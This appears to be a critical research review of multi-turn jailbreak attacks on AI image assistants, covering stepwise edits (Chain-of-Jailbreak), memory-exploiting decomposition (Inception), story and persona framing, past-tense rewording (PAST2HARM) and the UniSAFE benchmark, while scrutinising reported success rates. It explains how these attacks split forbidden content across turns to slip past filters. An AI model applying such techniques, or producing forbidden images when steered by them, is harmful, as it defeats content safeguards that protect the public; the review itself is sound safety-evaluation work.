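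| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29% | 33% | 23% | 29% | 32% | 11% |
| Average | 44% | 49% | 45% | 39% | 51% | 39% |

Insert-then-delete has the highest average. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the edit usually involves a harmless word. The instruction to delete "not" contains nothing for a filter to catch, whereas the other two methods have to introduce the sensitive word in the second turn. The explanation is plausible, but the advantage appears only on the Gemini services. On GPT-4V, insert-then-delete did slightly worse than change-then-change-back. If each operation accounted for a third of the sequences, differences under about seven points could be due to chance, even ignoring the clustering by seed. All the differences between operations on the OpenAI services are smaller than that.

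The figures for GPT-4o are also slightly inconsistent. Its overall rate is 62.3%, but its rates for the three operations are 63%, 65% and 65%, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Some sequences may not have fitted any of the three operations, or the researchers may have calculated the breakdown from a slightly different set of sequences.

Word-level edits worked better than character-level edits on all four services. A first poster with one letter missing, such as "re balloon", still closely resembles the forbidden one, so the safeguards could often detect it. A word-level edit changes the first poster enough to get it past the safeguards.

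The average for image edits hides the largest difference in the table. They were the most successful type of edit on GPT-4o, at 72%, and by far the least successful on Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 11%. Wang and colleagues suggest that safeguards detect image edits more easily because they change the picture noticeably. That would fit the Gemini results, but it can't explain why image edits did better than word edits on GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have had a better output check, or it may have failed to make the requested edits. It is impossible to tell which without separate counts of refusals and harmless pictures.

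Average success also varied by category of harm, from 32% for child abuse to 58% for animal abuse. Some categories contain only about 15 seeds, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones could change the ranking of categories.

### Slogans and pictures

Only 19.3% of the prompt sets in CoJ-Bench generate and edit pictures without slogans, so the headline rates mostly measure how often an assistant wrote forbidden words. Wang and colleagues give no separate success rate for pictures without writing. The image column in the table can't serve as one because it also includes slogans into which the assistant inserts a drawing.

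Wang and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker might use the assistant, even though anyone can put a forbidden slogan on a picture with ordinary software. They argue that image models make more vivid and detailed pictures, which people are more likely to share, and that the attack also works for images that contain no words. The second reason matters more because a convincing scene is much harder to make by hand than a poster, and stepwise editing is most worrying if it can produce one. The study shows examples of such scenes, but its image results suggest that success depended greatly on the service.

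### Longer chains

All the rates so far come from two-step sequences. Wang and colleagues' chains of three to five steps succeeded more often. They say this is because a longer chain can split the sensitive word itself, as if the attacker first added "r" to the poster and then "ed".

The per-seed results suggest that another two-step sequence would have worked on roughly 21% of the 50 failures from which they built these chains on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and roughly 46% on GPT-4o. This estimate uses the same simple assumption as before, that some seeds always resist and the rest are equally vulnerable. A gain of that size is therefore not evidence that longer chains work better.

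The further rise from three steps to five is harder to explain as ordinary retrying. But a language model wrote the original short chains, while people wrote the longer ones knowing that the short ones had failed, so human wording may account for some of the improvement. A cleaner test would have the same author write chains of every length for seeds chosen without regard to earlier failures.

### What the results say about newer systems

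The four services are now outdated. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, traces ChatGPT's move from DALL·E to GPT-4o's built-in image generation and then to GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5. OpenAI has since replaced those models.

Each "edit" in the experiment was a new drawing made from a new prompt, because ChatGPT passed only text to DALL·E 3. When a user asked it to delete "not" from a poster, the new prompt almost certainly had to contain the whole forbidden sentence for the poster to come out right. Yet ChatGPT had refused the same request when the user made it directly. This suggests that the direct refusals came mainly from the chat model or from a check on the user's message, and that whatever examined the assembled prompt and the finished picture was less strict. Wang and colleagues also tried a defence consistent with this explanation, in which the assistant describes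 the picture and judges its safety before drawing it.

Newer systems can edit the existing picture, though early ones did so imperfectly. In *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), GPT-4o changed only the colour of a chair when asked to, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes changed its shape or position as well. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to modify a chair in another picture, it removed a decorative panel from the wall instead. In the same tests, users of Gemini 2.0 Flash had to re-upload the previous picture at every step. A stricter check of the assembled text might have stopped many of the 2024 attacks, but it could have less information to use when a model edits the picture itself.

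Nobody appears to have published a re-run of CoJ-Bench on the image models of 2025 or 2026. Researchers who test newer editors have built their own benchmarks. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) tests GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana Pro and others on 1,054 images that carry the instructions visually. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) tests GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and several other models on 766 cases. UniSAFE includes multi-turn editing but uses its own cases. These results can't show whether the 62.3% on GPT-4o has since gone up or down.

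*TYPO* (2026) provides better evidence that writing in pictures remains a weak point. Its single-prompt attack, which relies on images dense with written instructions, succeeded more than 90% of the time in every setting tested on GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 5.0 Lite and Qwen-Image-2. On GPT-Image-2, it needed an average of 2.61 queries for each harmful request, at a cost of less than four cents. The attack refines its prompts rather than editing a picture over several turns, so its success rate doesn't predict how well Chain-of-Jailbreak would work. But it shows that an attacker may not need a chain of edits to get forbidden text into a picture.

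## What does the assistant's memory of the conversation add?

An instruction to delete "not" from a poster works only if the assistant still has the poster, or a description of it, from the turn before. *Inception* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack built around this dependence, which targets the step where a pipeline system merges the earlier turns into one request for the image model. Zhao and colleagues released the first version in April 2025 and presented a much revised one at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. For the revision, they used stronger filters and tested three commercial services instead of one. Their claimed lead over the best rival attack rose from 14 points to 20.

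### Three ways to remember a conversation

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three memory designs, all of them available in LangChain, a popular open-source toolkit for building assistants.

With a *full history*, the system joins every message and reply into one long prompt. In the balloon conversation, the image model would receive the request for a clown in the park, then the request for a white balloon, then the instruction to make it red. The model would have to infer that the red balloon replaces the white one.

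With a *running summary*, a language model condenses the conversation after each exchange. The image model might then receive "a clown in a park holding a red balloon". This is shorter and clearer, but the summary may drop details such as the raised hand.

With *retrieval*, the system stores each message as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It passes on only the stored messages that best match the new one. "Make the balloon red" is closer in meaning to the message about the white balloon than to the one about the clown in the park, so the system may leave out the clown message.

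Zhao and colleagues tested how well each design preserves a request spread over several turns. They switched off the filters, split test prompts across turns and compared the merged text with the original prompt, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match and 0.8 or more can indicate the same meaning. On one set of prompts, the full history scored 0.880, retrieval 0.801 and the summary 0.755. On another, the summary scored 0.817 and retrieval 0.650. Zhao and colleagues suggest that retrieval missed important parts because their design considered only five messages.

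### The attack and its simulated target

Commercial services hide their memory and filters, so Zhao and colleagues built a simulated image assistant called VisionFlow. It combines LangChain's memory designs with Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open image model. In the main tests, it used the full conversation history, and OpenAI's moderation models checked each message and each finished picture.

Inception is a decomposition attack. A program splits the forbidden request along its grammatical structure and sends the parts as separate turns. If the system refuses a part, a language model restates it at greater length and the program splits it again, until every part passes or the attacker runs out of queries. The attacker needs to know only whether each part passed. If the clown service refused the word "clown", for example, the program would keep reworking that word and leave the part about the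 balloon unchanged.

GPT-4o judged whether the final picture was unsafe. To check its judgments, three of the researchers labelled a sample of pictures and discarded any on which their labels differed. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 96.9% of the rest, and it never labelled a safe picture unsafe, but this check covered only the clear cases.

| Prompt set | Inception's ASR | Best rival's ASR | Inception's average queries |
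|---|---|---|---|
| VBCDE, 100 prompts | 32.3% | 12.3% (SneakyPrompt) | 12.2 |
| UnsafeDiff, a smaller set | 28.7% | 16.7% (DACA) | 10.3 |
| I2P, 1,000 prompts | 26.8% | 9.2% (DACA) | 10.5 |

DACA is the single-round attack by Deng and Chen that preceded Chain-of-Jailbreak. SneakyPrompt needed about 34 queries per prompt on the two smaller sets, roughly three times as many as Inception.

The 20-point lead is on the first set only, and the lead on the second is 12 points. The first set has 100 prompts, but its success rates aren't whole percentages, so they must average repeated attempts. The rates on both sets end in .0, .3 or .7, which fits 300 attempts per set, or three per prompt in the first set and more per prompt in the smaller second one. Repeating a prompt gives less information than trying a different one, so the results on the second set are quite uncertain. The third set is much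 better evidence. Zhao and colleagues chose its 1,000 prompts from a larger collection because they had high scores for producing inappropriate pictures, and Inception still led by almost 18 points. But they give no SneakyPrompt result for that set.

A sequence that works once will often work again, even though the image model's process is random. When Zhao and colleagues sent the same sequences to the same system a second time, the ASR fell only from 32.3% to 26.3% on the first set and from 28.7% to 21.3% on the second. An attacker can therefore often reuse a working sequence or share it with others.

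### Which parts of the attack matter

On UnsafeDiff, Zhao and colleagues also changed or removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version of the attack | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 28.7% | 10.3 |
| No division; a language model rewrites the whole request | 16.7% | not reported |
| Division into parts of equal length | 18.3% | 8.0 |
| Division at punctuation marks | 25.3% | 11.7 |
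| Refused parts dropped | 19.0% | 4.0 |
| Refused parts replaced, not divided again | 24.7% | 5.7 |

Without division, the attack did exactly as well as DACA, which also has a language model rewrite the request as a single prompt. Division added 12 points, but it probably also gave the attacker more chances to learn from refusals, so the gain may not come from memory alone.

How the program divides the request seems to matter less. Cutting at punctuation marks came within 3.4 points of the full grammatical analysis, and replacing refused parts came within 4 points while using about half the queries. With so few prompts, these gaps could easily be chance. Dropping the refused parts did almost 10 points worse because they are often what made the original request forbidden, so without the clown, for example, the service draws only a red balloon in an empty park.

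### Does a better memory make a system easier to attack?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems with more effective memory are easier to attack, because better memory captures what the user wants even when that is harmful. They support this with new attacks on the second prompt set, which they say succeeded 40% of the time with the full history as memory and 30% with the summary. But their main results give 28.7% for the full history on the same set. The 40% may be left over from an earlier round of tests with different filters.

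Their figures for re-used sequences also conflict with the claim:

| Memory design | Similarity of merged text to original, second set | Re-use ASR, first set | Re-use ASR, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.880 | 26.3% | 21.3% |
| Running summary | 0.755 | 28.0% | 25.7% |
| Retrieval | 0.801 | 18.7% | 18.0% |

On the second set, the summary preserved the text of the request worst and was the easiest to attack. Attacks succeeded more often with the summary than with the full history on both sets, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Even so, the results don't support the idea that the most faithful memory is the most dangerous. A summary may be easier to attack because it gives the image model a clean description to draw, while a full history still contains the white balloon that the user has since changed to red, and the model may draw both.

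The attack worked least well with retrieval on both sets. Retrieval considered only five messages and the attack used more than ten queries on average, so some of the parts probably never reached the image model. The results therefore support the weaker claim that a system has to remember enough of the parts to put them together. A service could protect itself by remembering less, but it would also become worse at editing for ordinary users who build up a picture over ten turns.

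The comparison covers only text memory. In a unified multimodal model, the image can also keep the clown in context for the next turn, and VisionFlow has no equivalent.

### Too few turns, or too little meaning

Zhao and colleagues report that the attack can fail by running out of queries before every part is mild enough to pass. When they raised the query limit, fresh attacks succeeded steadily more often. Re-used sequences worked best if they had been found with a limit of 20, and less well if the limit had been higher. The researchers suggest that a longer search fits the sequence too closely to one random outcome of the image model, so it may not work on another.

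Refusals may hinder Inception more on a real service than in VisionFlow. Inception submits a part and, if the system refuses it, continues in the same conversation. In DeVilling's experiment, ChatGPT refused almost every later image request in a conversation once it had refused to remove the watermark. A block like that would stop Inception at the first refused part, unless the attacker had already worked out a sequence of acceptable parts on another system.

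The second failure is a loss of meaning. Zhao and colleagues blame repeated summarising, which can gradually weaken the original request. Their example is the violent scene that came out as one person merely dominating another. But the parts had already lost their explicit violence before the assistant received them, so the attacker's own rewording seems to have caused most of the loss. The memory would be at fault if, for example, the attacker described a white face, a red nose and enormous shoes, and the summary reduced them to "a street performer". The full history avoids this because it keeps the original words, although the image model may still overlook some of them in a long prompt.

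### Higher success on commercial services

For the commercial tests, Zhao and colleagues ran Inception against VisionFlow and then sent the resulting sequences to the chat products. They tested two competing methods the same way, and SneakyPrompt was the better of the two.

| System, as Zhao and colleagues name it | Inception | SneakyPrompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionFlow, first prompt set | 32.3% | 12.3% | 2.6 |
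| DALL·E 3 with ChatGPT 5 | 48.0% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| Imagen with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 21.7% | 2.4 |
| Aurora with Grok 3 | 56.7% | 27.3% | 2.1 |

One would expect the opposite, because the sequences had been fitted to VisionFlow and a commercial assistant has a chat model that can refuse requests, in addition to any filters. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which prompts they used or how many attempts they made. If they sent only the sequences that had already worked in VisionFlow, then 48.0% would be a share of those successes, or only about 16% of the first prompt set. The rates suggest that they used a full set, because they also end in .0, .3 or .7, which fits 300 attempts. But this is an inference from rounding, so any comparison with VisionFlow is provisional.

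If the prompts were comparable, the ratios help to explain the rise. SneakyPrompt uses a single prompt and doesn't rely on earlier turns. If the commercial services had been easier to attack because they remembered conversations better, Inception's success rate should have risen by a larger factor than SneakyPrompt's. Both attacks succeeded more often, but the ratio between them stayed the same or fell. A less strict output check would produce roughly this pattern, because it multiplies every attack's chance of success by about the same factor.

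Companies have a reason to be less strict than VisionFlow, since refusing harmless requests drives customers away. Google Cloud's *Edit images with Gemini* describes filters that offer "a more flexible and less restrictive experience". But this documentation is for developers and does not show how the Gemini chat product filtered pictures during the tests.

Better drawing could also have raised the ASR on the commercial services. On a score for how closely each picture matches the text of the original request, Inception reached 0.325 to 0.332 on those services and 0.247 on VisionFlow's first set. VisionFlow scored only 0.283 on that set even when Zhao and colleagues gave it the undivided prompts with the filters off. A model that draws the requested scene more faithfully produces more harmful content for the judge to detect. But when they replaced Stable Diffusion 3.5 with two other open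 models, the ASR changed by no more than two points, so drawing ability alone may not explain a rise of 16 to 24 points.

Some of the pictures may not have required an attack. The judge used the researchers' own definitions, which count sexually suggestive content as unsafe, and a company may allow some of what those definitions prohibit. Wang and colleagues screened out requests that would have worked without an attack, but Zhao and colleagues' comparison includes no direct requests, so we can't tell how many of the 48.0% ChatGPT would have drawn if asked directly.

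They reported the attack and possible defences to the operators of all three services before publishing, and the operators may have changed their systems since.

### Were those models really behind the services?

At least one of the names in the table is doubtful. OpenAI moved ChatGPT from DALL·E 3 to 4o image generation in March 2025, before it released GPT-5. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a developer guide to the image tool that chat models can call, lists GPT-5 among the supported chat models and states that the image model is "always a GPT Image model", which DALL·E 3 is not. The guide covers the developer interface, not ChatGPT, and a product can keep an older model available beside a newer one, so this doesn't prove that Zhao and colleagues were mistaken.

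The evidence on Google's service is similar. Google Cloud's developer documentation describes conversational image editing with a Gemini 2.5 Flash image model, which is separate from Imagen. Zhao and colleagues cite the Gemini app's address as their source for Imagen, with a listed access date of October 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Flash existed. For Aurora, they cite Grok's image page as of July 2025, and nothing in the other documents contradicts them.

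The labels matter because Inception is meant to exploit the merging of earlier text. If ChatGPT was using a GPT Image model, the earlier pictures could have reached the next turn directly. The 48.0% would still be a result for a real product, and arguably a more useful one because it would apply to a newer design, but it would not show that merging text is the weak point. To show that, researchers would have to send the same parts to a system whose memory they could change, as Zhao and colleagues did in VisionFlow, where they found modest differences between designs.

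### Memory outside the chat window

Zhao and colleagues also say that the chat products have this kind of memory but the developer interfaces do not. They give several reasons, including that these interfaces usually treat each request separately and that developers pay for every token they send, which makes long histories expensive.

This no longer holds for OpenAI. Its newer guide, also titled *Image generation*, describes two interfaces: the Image API, which suits single requests, and the Responses API, which supports whole conversations. A developer can continue a conversation by sending the previous response's identifier with the new message. In OpenAI's example, the first message asks for a cat hugging an otter and the second is "Now make it look realistic", which makes sense only in light of the first. By default, the model decides whether to edit the existing picture or draw a new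 one, but the developer can require either. Google's conversational editing is another exception. In its example, a user uploads a picture of a blue car, turns it into a convertible, makes it yellow and adds a spoiler.

Any company that builds an image assistant on these interfaces can therefore give it a memory with very little work, and may expose it to the same kind of attack. According to the guide to OpenAI's image tool, the chat model automatically rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it, and the developer can read the rewritten prompt. Users of the chat products may not be able to see it. OpenAI's published example shows only the first turn of a conversation, but a developer could make a few harmless edits and check whether the rewritten version of "make the balloon red" mentions the clown. This would show whether a text filter at that point would be enough for this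 interface.

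## Do personas, stories and historical framings make escalation easier?

A conversation's memory holds the parts of a forbidden request along with anything the user has written about the purpose of the pictures, the role the assistant should play and the story the pictures belong to. For example, a user who wants a clown with a red balloon might first say that the pictures are for a history of the travelling circus.

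A persona, story or historical framing can help an attacker in two ways. It can change how the assistant interprets a request, so that a clown with a balloon looks like a historical record rather than a breach of the rule. This is the main effect of a persona such as "museum illustrator". The framing can also give the user a scene to alter in later edits, which is the main effect of starting with an empty fairground. A 1920 circus poster showing a clown and a white balloon likewise gives the user something to recolour.

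A study could run the same edits with and without the frame to test whether it changes how the assistant reads requests or only supplies a scene. If it changes how the assistant reads them, the assistant should refuse fewer of the edits with the frame. If it only supplies a scene, starting from any other acceptable picture of a clown should work just as well.

### Telling a story to a pipeline system

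Chain-of-Attack is a multi-turn attack on text chatbots that places a harmful request in a harmless setting, such as a chemistry course, and uses feedback from a scoring model to refine its messages. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to image systems for comparison with Inception, using GPT-3.5 to write the messages.

They argue that such stories work poorly on image systems because an image model bases the picture on the whole prompt, including the story. If the user spends four turns on a lesson in circus history before mentioning the balloon, the model may draw the teacher and pupils and reduce the clown to a picture on the wall. Personas also work poorly, because an image model can't take on a role.

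The results on VisionFlow, their simulated pipeline, fit this account. Chain-of-Attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first prompt set, 5.3% on the second and 2.4% on the 1,000 prompts from I2P. It also used more queries than Inception on all three sets.

But VisionFlow was a poor place to test whether a frame makes a request seem legitimate, because it has no chat model to assess a history student's request. A scholarly tone might still lower a moderation score, but in this system the story is mostly a disadvantage.

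The commercial services do have a chat model, and Chain-of-Attack improved more than its rivals when Zhao and colleagues moved to them:

| Service | Chain-of-Attack's ASR | Its rise over VisionFlow | SneakyPrompt's rise | Inception's rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.3% | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Gemini | 12.0% | 2.6 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Grok | 17.7% | 3.8 times | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |

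Each service's rises are relative to the results for the first prompt set on VisionFlow. A less strict output check should raise all three attacks' success rates by about the same factor, so the extra gain may come from the stories making chat models more likely to comply. The gain is weak evidence for this, though. If each rate comes from 300 attempts, as the rounding suggests, Chain-of-Attack succeeded only 14 times on VisionFlow.

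The pictures also matched the original request less closely. Chain-of-Attack's score for this match fell from 0.211 on VisionFlow to between 0.148 and 0.195 on the commercial services, while Inception's score rose. So the stories may have got past the safeguards more often but also produced more pictures that didn't fit the request. An attacker who wrote for image models from the start could probably do better, for example by ending the story with a request that leaves out the classroom.

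### Stories in a model that keeps its pictures

In a unified multimodal model, the circus poster itself can provide the framing for the next turn, so the next message can be as short as "make the balloon red". The earlier messages can still influence how the model interprets this one without adding pupils and blackboards to the picture. However, the result is still a poster, so an attacker who wants a convincing photograph of the clown needs more turns to remove the framing.

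*The Plot Twist* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unified models carry a story from one turn to the next. In the attack, the model draws a scene from before a harmful event and another from after it, but never the event itself. In the third turn, it must choose the question that best fits the story from a list containing one harmful question, and answer it. Janus-Pro, an open unified model, gave an unsafe answer to 94.61% of the requests in AdvBench. The rate was 85.00% when a single message contained the same descriptions, pictures and final question.

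The story was therefore effective even without separate turns, and it didn't depend much on pictures. In single-message tests on HarmBench, another set of requests, a story told only in words reached 75.80%, and one told in words and pictures reached 75.25%. These are also rates of harmful *text*. They show that a unified model can use pictures it made earlier as context for a later answer, but not that this context would lead it to draw something forbidden.

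Current image assistants can tell a coherent story across several pictures. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, adapted 55 hateful stories from posts on the forum 4chan into sequences of two to five pictures. Each picture shows an ordinary scene, and the hateful meaning appears only when the pictures are viewed in order. If the clown service also banned stories about clowns who steal balloons, the first picture might show a child holding a balloon next to a clown, and the second might show the same child in tears as the clown walks away with a bulging coat.

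Leng and colleagues tried every story in two languages and three visual styles, three times each, on three Gemini image models and two GPT image models. That made 990 sessions per model, all with the earlier turns kept. The models failed to finish only 2.2% to 6.2% of the sessions, counting both refusals and technical errors. Human annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the finished sets hateful, or about 79% to 94% of all sessions. The two models with the lowest rates often garbled the Chinese text in their images, but both had rates of about 97% or higher in English.

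This result is a poor guide to the effect of framing, because the story is itself the harmful content and so can't draw attention away from it. The requests needn't become more severe from turn to turn, and the harm lies in the set of pictures rather than in one edited picture. Leng and colleagues also didn't ask for the same stories openly, so we can't tell from their rates how many refusals the gradual telling avoided.

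### Historical framing in PAST2HARM

PAST2HARM, released in May 2026, combines past-tense framing with escalation. It comes from Mukhopadhyay's *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (2026) and builds on Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that text models refuse harmful requests less often when the requests are phrased in the past tense. This may be because refusal training consists mostly of present-tense commands, so models learn to treat a question about the past as history.

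A language model first rewrites the request as a historical question. For the clown service, this might be a question about how circus clowns once carried their red balloons. What happens next depends on a judge, GPT-4o:

$$P_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E(P_i) & \text{if the judge counts the output of } P_i \text{ as a success,} \\ D(P_i) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

$P_i$ is the current prompt. $D$ strengthens the historical frame, for instance by naming a decade and referring to period handbills, and $E$ makes the request more severe. The attack succeeds on a request if any of up to $K$ prompts succeeds.

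Under this rule, escalation begins only after the attack has already succeeded, so it can't raise the ASR. The ASR measures how well historical wording works when the attacker has several tries. (Mukhopadhyay also writes that partial compliance triggers escalation, in which case some successes may have depended on it.)

The study uses 100 requests and gives more than one set of success rates:

| Model | PAST2HARM, abstract | PAST2HARM, eight prompts | Past tense only, eight prompts | Future tense, eight prompts |
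|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 83% | 69% | 57% | 30% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 67% | 56% | 41% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL) | 100% | 88% | 71% | 40% |

The rates in the abstract are 11 to 14 points higher than the detailed results for eight prompts, the largest number of prompts in those results. Another summary gives an average of 62.3% over the three models. This can't be an average over smaller prompt budgets, because the summary's other numbers imply a rate of at least 58% for GPT-Image-2, which never exceeds 56% in the detailed results. Mukhopadhyay doesn't explain the differences. The rates by category have a similar problem. The reported success rate for malware on SD-XL is 71%, but that category has nine requests, so six successes would give 67% and seven would give 78%.

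Any of these percentages could be off by more than ten points. The comparison between tenses is more useful, because an error that affects all the strategies alike wouldn't change their order. With the same number of prompts, the past tense scored 21 to 31 points higher than the future tense on every model. Both versions reword the request, so rewording alone doesn't explain the gap.

The study gives no rate for direct requests to the two commercial models. For SD-XL, an open image model from 2023 that Mukhopadhyay ran on a local machine, the rate is 31% for direct requests and 71% for the past tense. That gap is odd because SD-XL's main safeguard is a classifier that checks the finished picture rather than the prompt, so phrasing a request as a historical question can't get it past a refusal.

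The frame probably helped with SD-XL by giving the model something to draw. The requests come from a benchmark for text models, and many are for an email, a letter or a program. A question about how people once did something suggests a scene, which an image model can handle much better. This second role of a frame may also explain part of the gain on the commercial models.

The results also depend on the judge. GPT-4o both steered the attack and decided which outputs succeeded. Two people who checked 200 of its verdicts agreed with 91.5% and 90.0% of them, so the verdicts weren't arbitrary. But when Mukhopadhyay raised the score needed for success on SD-XL from 0.3 to 0.7, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 76%. One of the listed successes is a picture of unclothed prehistoric people, which might be acceptable in a museum.

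### Severity over ten turns

The study measured escalation by having GPT-4o rate the severity of each output from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful version of the original request. The median score rose from 0.41 at turn one to 0.71 at turn six, then fell to 0.56 at turn ten. Mukhopadhyay infers that a model is most vulnerable in the middle of a conversation, and that safety training takes effect again as the history grows longer. In one example, a campaign that began by ridiculing overweight people had become one for self-acceptance by turn 16.

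That explanation requires the models to have received the earlier turns, and Mukhopadhyay never reports sending them. In the study's notation, each model receives only the current prompt, without the $H_{t-1}$ that stands for earlier turns in a real conversation. SD-XL certainly received no earlier turns, since it draws from one prompt at a time, yet its scores are in the same pooled median. "Turn six" may therefore mean only the sixth rewritten prompt. If so, the decline can't be a reaction to a long conversation. The rewritten prompts may have drifted away from the original request, as repeated paraphrases tend to do.

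It is also unclear when the turn count begins. Mukhopadhyay describes starting from an output that already complies, but an output needs a score of 0.5 to count as a success, and the median score doesn't reach that until turn three. The early part of the curve may show attempts to get a first success, before escalation begins.

All 20 requests with published scores peak at turn six, which is unusually regular for material ranging from forged documents to hate speech. The ridicule campaign peaks at turn eight in the study's discussion of the example but at turn six in its table of scores. The attack is also supposed to stop after two steps without an increase in severity, so a request that peaked at turn six should never have reached turn ten. The later scores must come from a different procedure, which Mukhopadhyay doesn't describe.

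Even if the curve is right, it gives defenders little reassurance, because the median is still higher at turn ten than at turn one, and an attacker can save the picture from turn six and ignore the rest.

Transfer tests between models suggest that the wording mattered more than the conversation. Prompts developed with PAST2HARM on one model succeeded on another 53% to 56% of the time. On GPT-Image-2, these transferred prompts did about as well as a full eight-step attack on that model. If Mukhopadhyay transferred only prompts that had already succeeded, the comparison is biased in their favor, but they still worked without any build-up on the new model.

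### Demonstrations and real misuse

*Semantic Chaining* (Pignati, 2026), published by the security company NeuralTrust, presents selected examples in which historical, educational and artistic framings led Grok 4 to make pictures it had refused when asked directly. It also includes some examples from Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. It gives no success rate, doesn't make clear whether the steps were separate turns, and recommends NeuralTrust's own product as the defence.

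None of these tests shows how people misuse image assistants in practice. Leng and colleagues cite cases in which political and extremist groups used generative AI to make and spread racist, antisemitic and xenophobic visual stories. They don't describe how those groups obtained the pictures, so it is unclear whether gradual escalation or direct requests are more common. Examining the pictures wouldn't settle this, and some may have come from open models with hardly any safeguards to get around. Companies that run image assistants could find out from their conversation logs, but only for pictures made on their own services.

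## How much does spreading a request over several turns add?

Several attack studies give no success rate for direct requests to the commercial services they tested. Without that rate, a high success rate for a multi-turn attack could mean that the service often allows direct requests too. To measure what the extra turns add, researchers would have to try to get the same forbidden image in one turn and in several, using the same system, the same judge and the same number of attempts.

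Lee and colleagues came closest to this in March 2026 with UniSAFE, their safety benchmark for unified models. They collected 20 unsafe triggers for each of 15 kinds of harm in pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded these into descriptions of whole scenes. The benchmark uses 781 of the descriptions as targets. (An appendix counts 862, but only 781 fits the benchmark's total number of test cases.)

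### One target, four ways of asking

The user requests each target image in four ways. Suppose the target is a clown at a birthday party holding a red balloon. In the *direct request*, the user describes the whole scene. In the *single edit*, the user supplies a picture of the clown with a white balloon and asks the assistant to match the balloon to the clown's nose. In the *combination*, the user supplies one picture of the clown holding a flower and another of a red balloon, and asks the assistant to replace the flower with the object in the other picture. In the *four-turn edit*, the user asks the assistant to draw the clown at the party, then raise the clown's hand, then put a string in it, and finally add "what belongs on the end, in the same colour as the nose".

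Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the edits and the four-turn sequences in advance. Two experts checked that each version could plausibly lead to the target, and a third settled disagreements. Three models then judged whether each final picture was harmful, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the average of their verdicts.

| Model | Direct request | Single edit | Combination | Four-turn edit | Four-turn minus direct |
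|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | +9.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | not supported | 60.2% | −6.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | not supported | 53.9% | −19.2 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | −38.4 |

On the two commercial models, requests spread over four turns succeeded more often than single-turn requests, but only by 5 to 10 percentage points. With 781 targets, a difference of less than about 4.5 points could easily be chance, and GPT-5's gain is only just above that. On the open-weight models, spreading the request over several turns made it less likely to succeed.

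Most of the gain on the commercial models doesn't depend on using several turns. A single edit raised the ASR by 2.6 points on GPT-5 and 7.6 on Gemini. Going from one edit to a four-turn sequence added only 2.3 more on each, which could be chance. GPT-5's highest ASR came from combining two pictures, which also takes a single message. The attacker seems to benefit mainly from dividing the forbidden content between words and pictures, and a user who already has a suitable picture can do that in one turn.

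Gemini's gain may also be slightly too high. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the version they tested on pictures, to draw the benchmark's harmless starting pictures, and they dropped any case in which it refused. The remaining cases therefore exclude some in which Gemini would have refused a harmless step.

The choice of judge changes the size of the gain but not its direction. GPT-5's gain ranges from 2.8 points with GPT-5 Nano as the judge to 6.8 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini's ranges from 8.7 to 11.6. People also rated the results for up to ten targets per kind of harm, on a scale from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a high-risk picture. Their average rating rose from 0.92 with direct requests to 1.03 with four turns for GPT-5, and from 1.42 to 1.77 for Gemini. On the same material, the model judges' average for GPT-5 rose by about 0.20, compared with 0.11 for people, so the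 model judges may exaggerate GPT-5's small gain.

Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.962 between the model judges and people. They calculated it from 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, and some of the tasks produce text. The correlation shows that the judges rank models and tasks much as people do, but not that they agree with people about individual pictures.

### Do refusals count as failures?

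Lee and colleagues define the ASR as the share of "generated outputs" that are harmful, which seems to exclude refusals. But they score refusals as 0 in their average risk rating, and they don't say explicitly whether the ASR includes them too.

The published averages suggest that it does. Let $r$ be the share of requests that the system refuses, $a$ the share that end in a harmful picture and $h$ the share that end in a high-risk one. A harmless picture scores 1, a moderately harmful one 2 and a high-risk one 3, so the average rating is

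$$(1-r-a) + 2(a-h) + 3h = 1 - r + a + h.$$

Under this formula, refusals could make up at most about two thirds of the safe results for GPT-5's combinations. If the ASR excluded refusals, the maximum would be about one third, which conflicts with the paper's statement that most of GPT-5's safe results were refusals.

The formula also gives a rough idea of where the extra successes came from. On the open models, which never refused, about 60% of harmful pictures were high-risk. If the same was true of the commercial models, GPT-5 refused about 64% of direct requests and 53% of four-turn sequences, and Gemini refused about 38% and 13%. By these estimates, refusals fell about twice as much as successes rose, because more than half of the additional pictures were harmless.

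If the ASR does exclude refusals, the same assumption gives gains of about 6 points on GPT-5 and 16 on Gemini as a share of all attempts. The gain on Gemini would then be larger than it appears in the table, but still far below the gains in the earlier attack studies.

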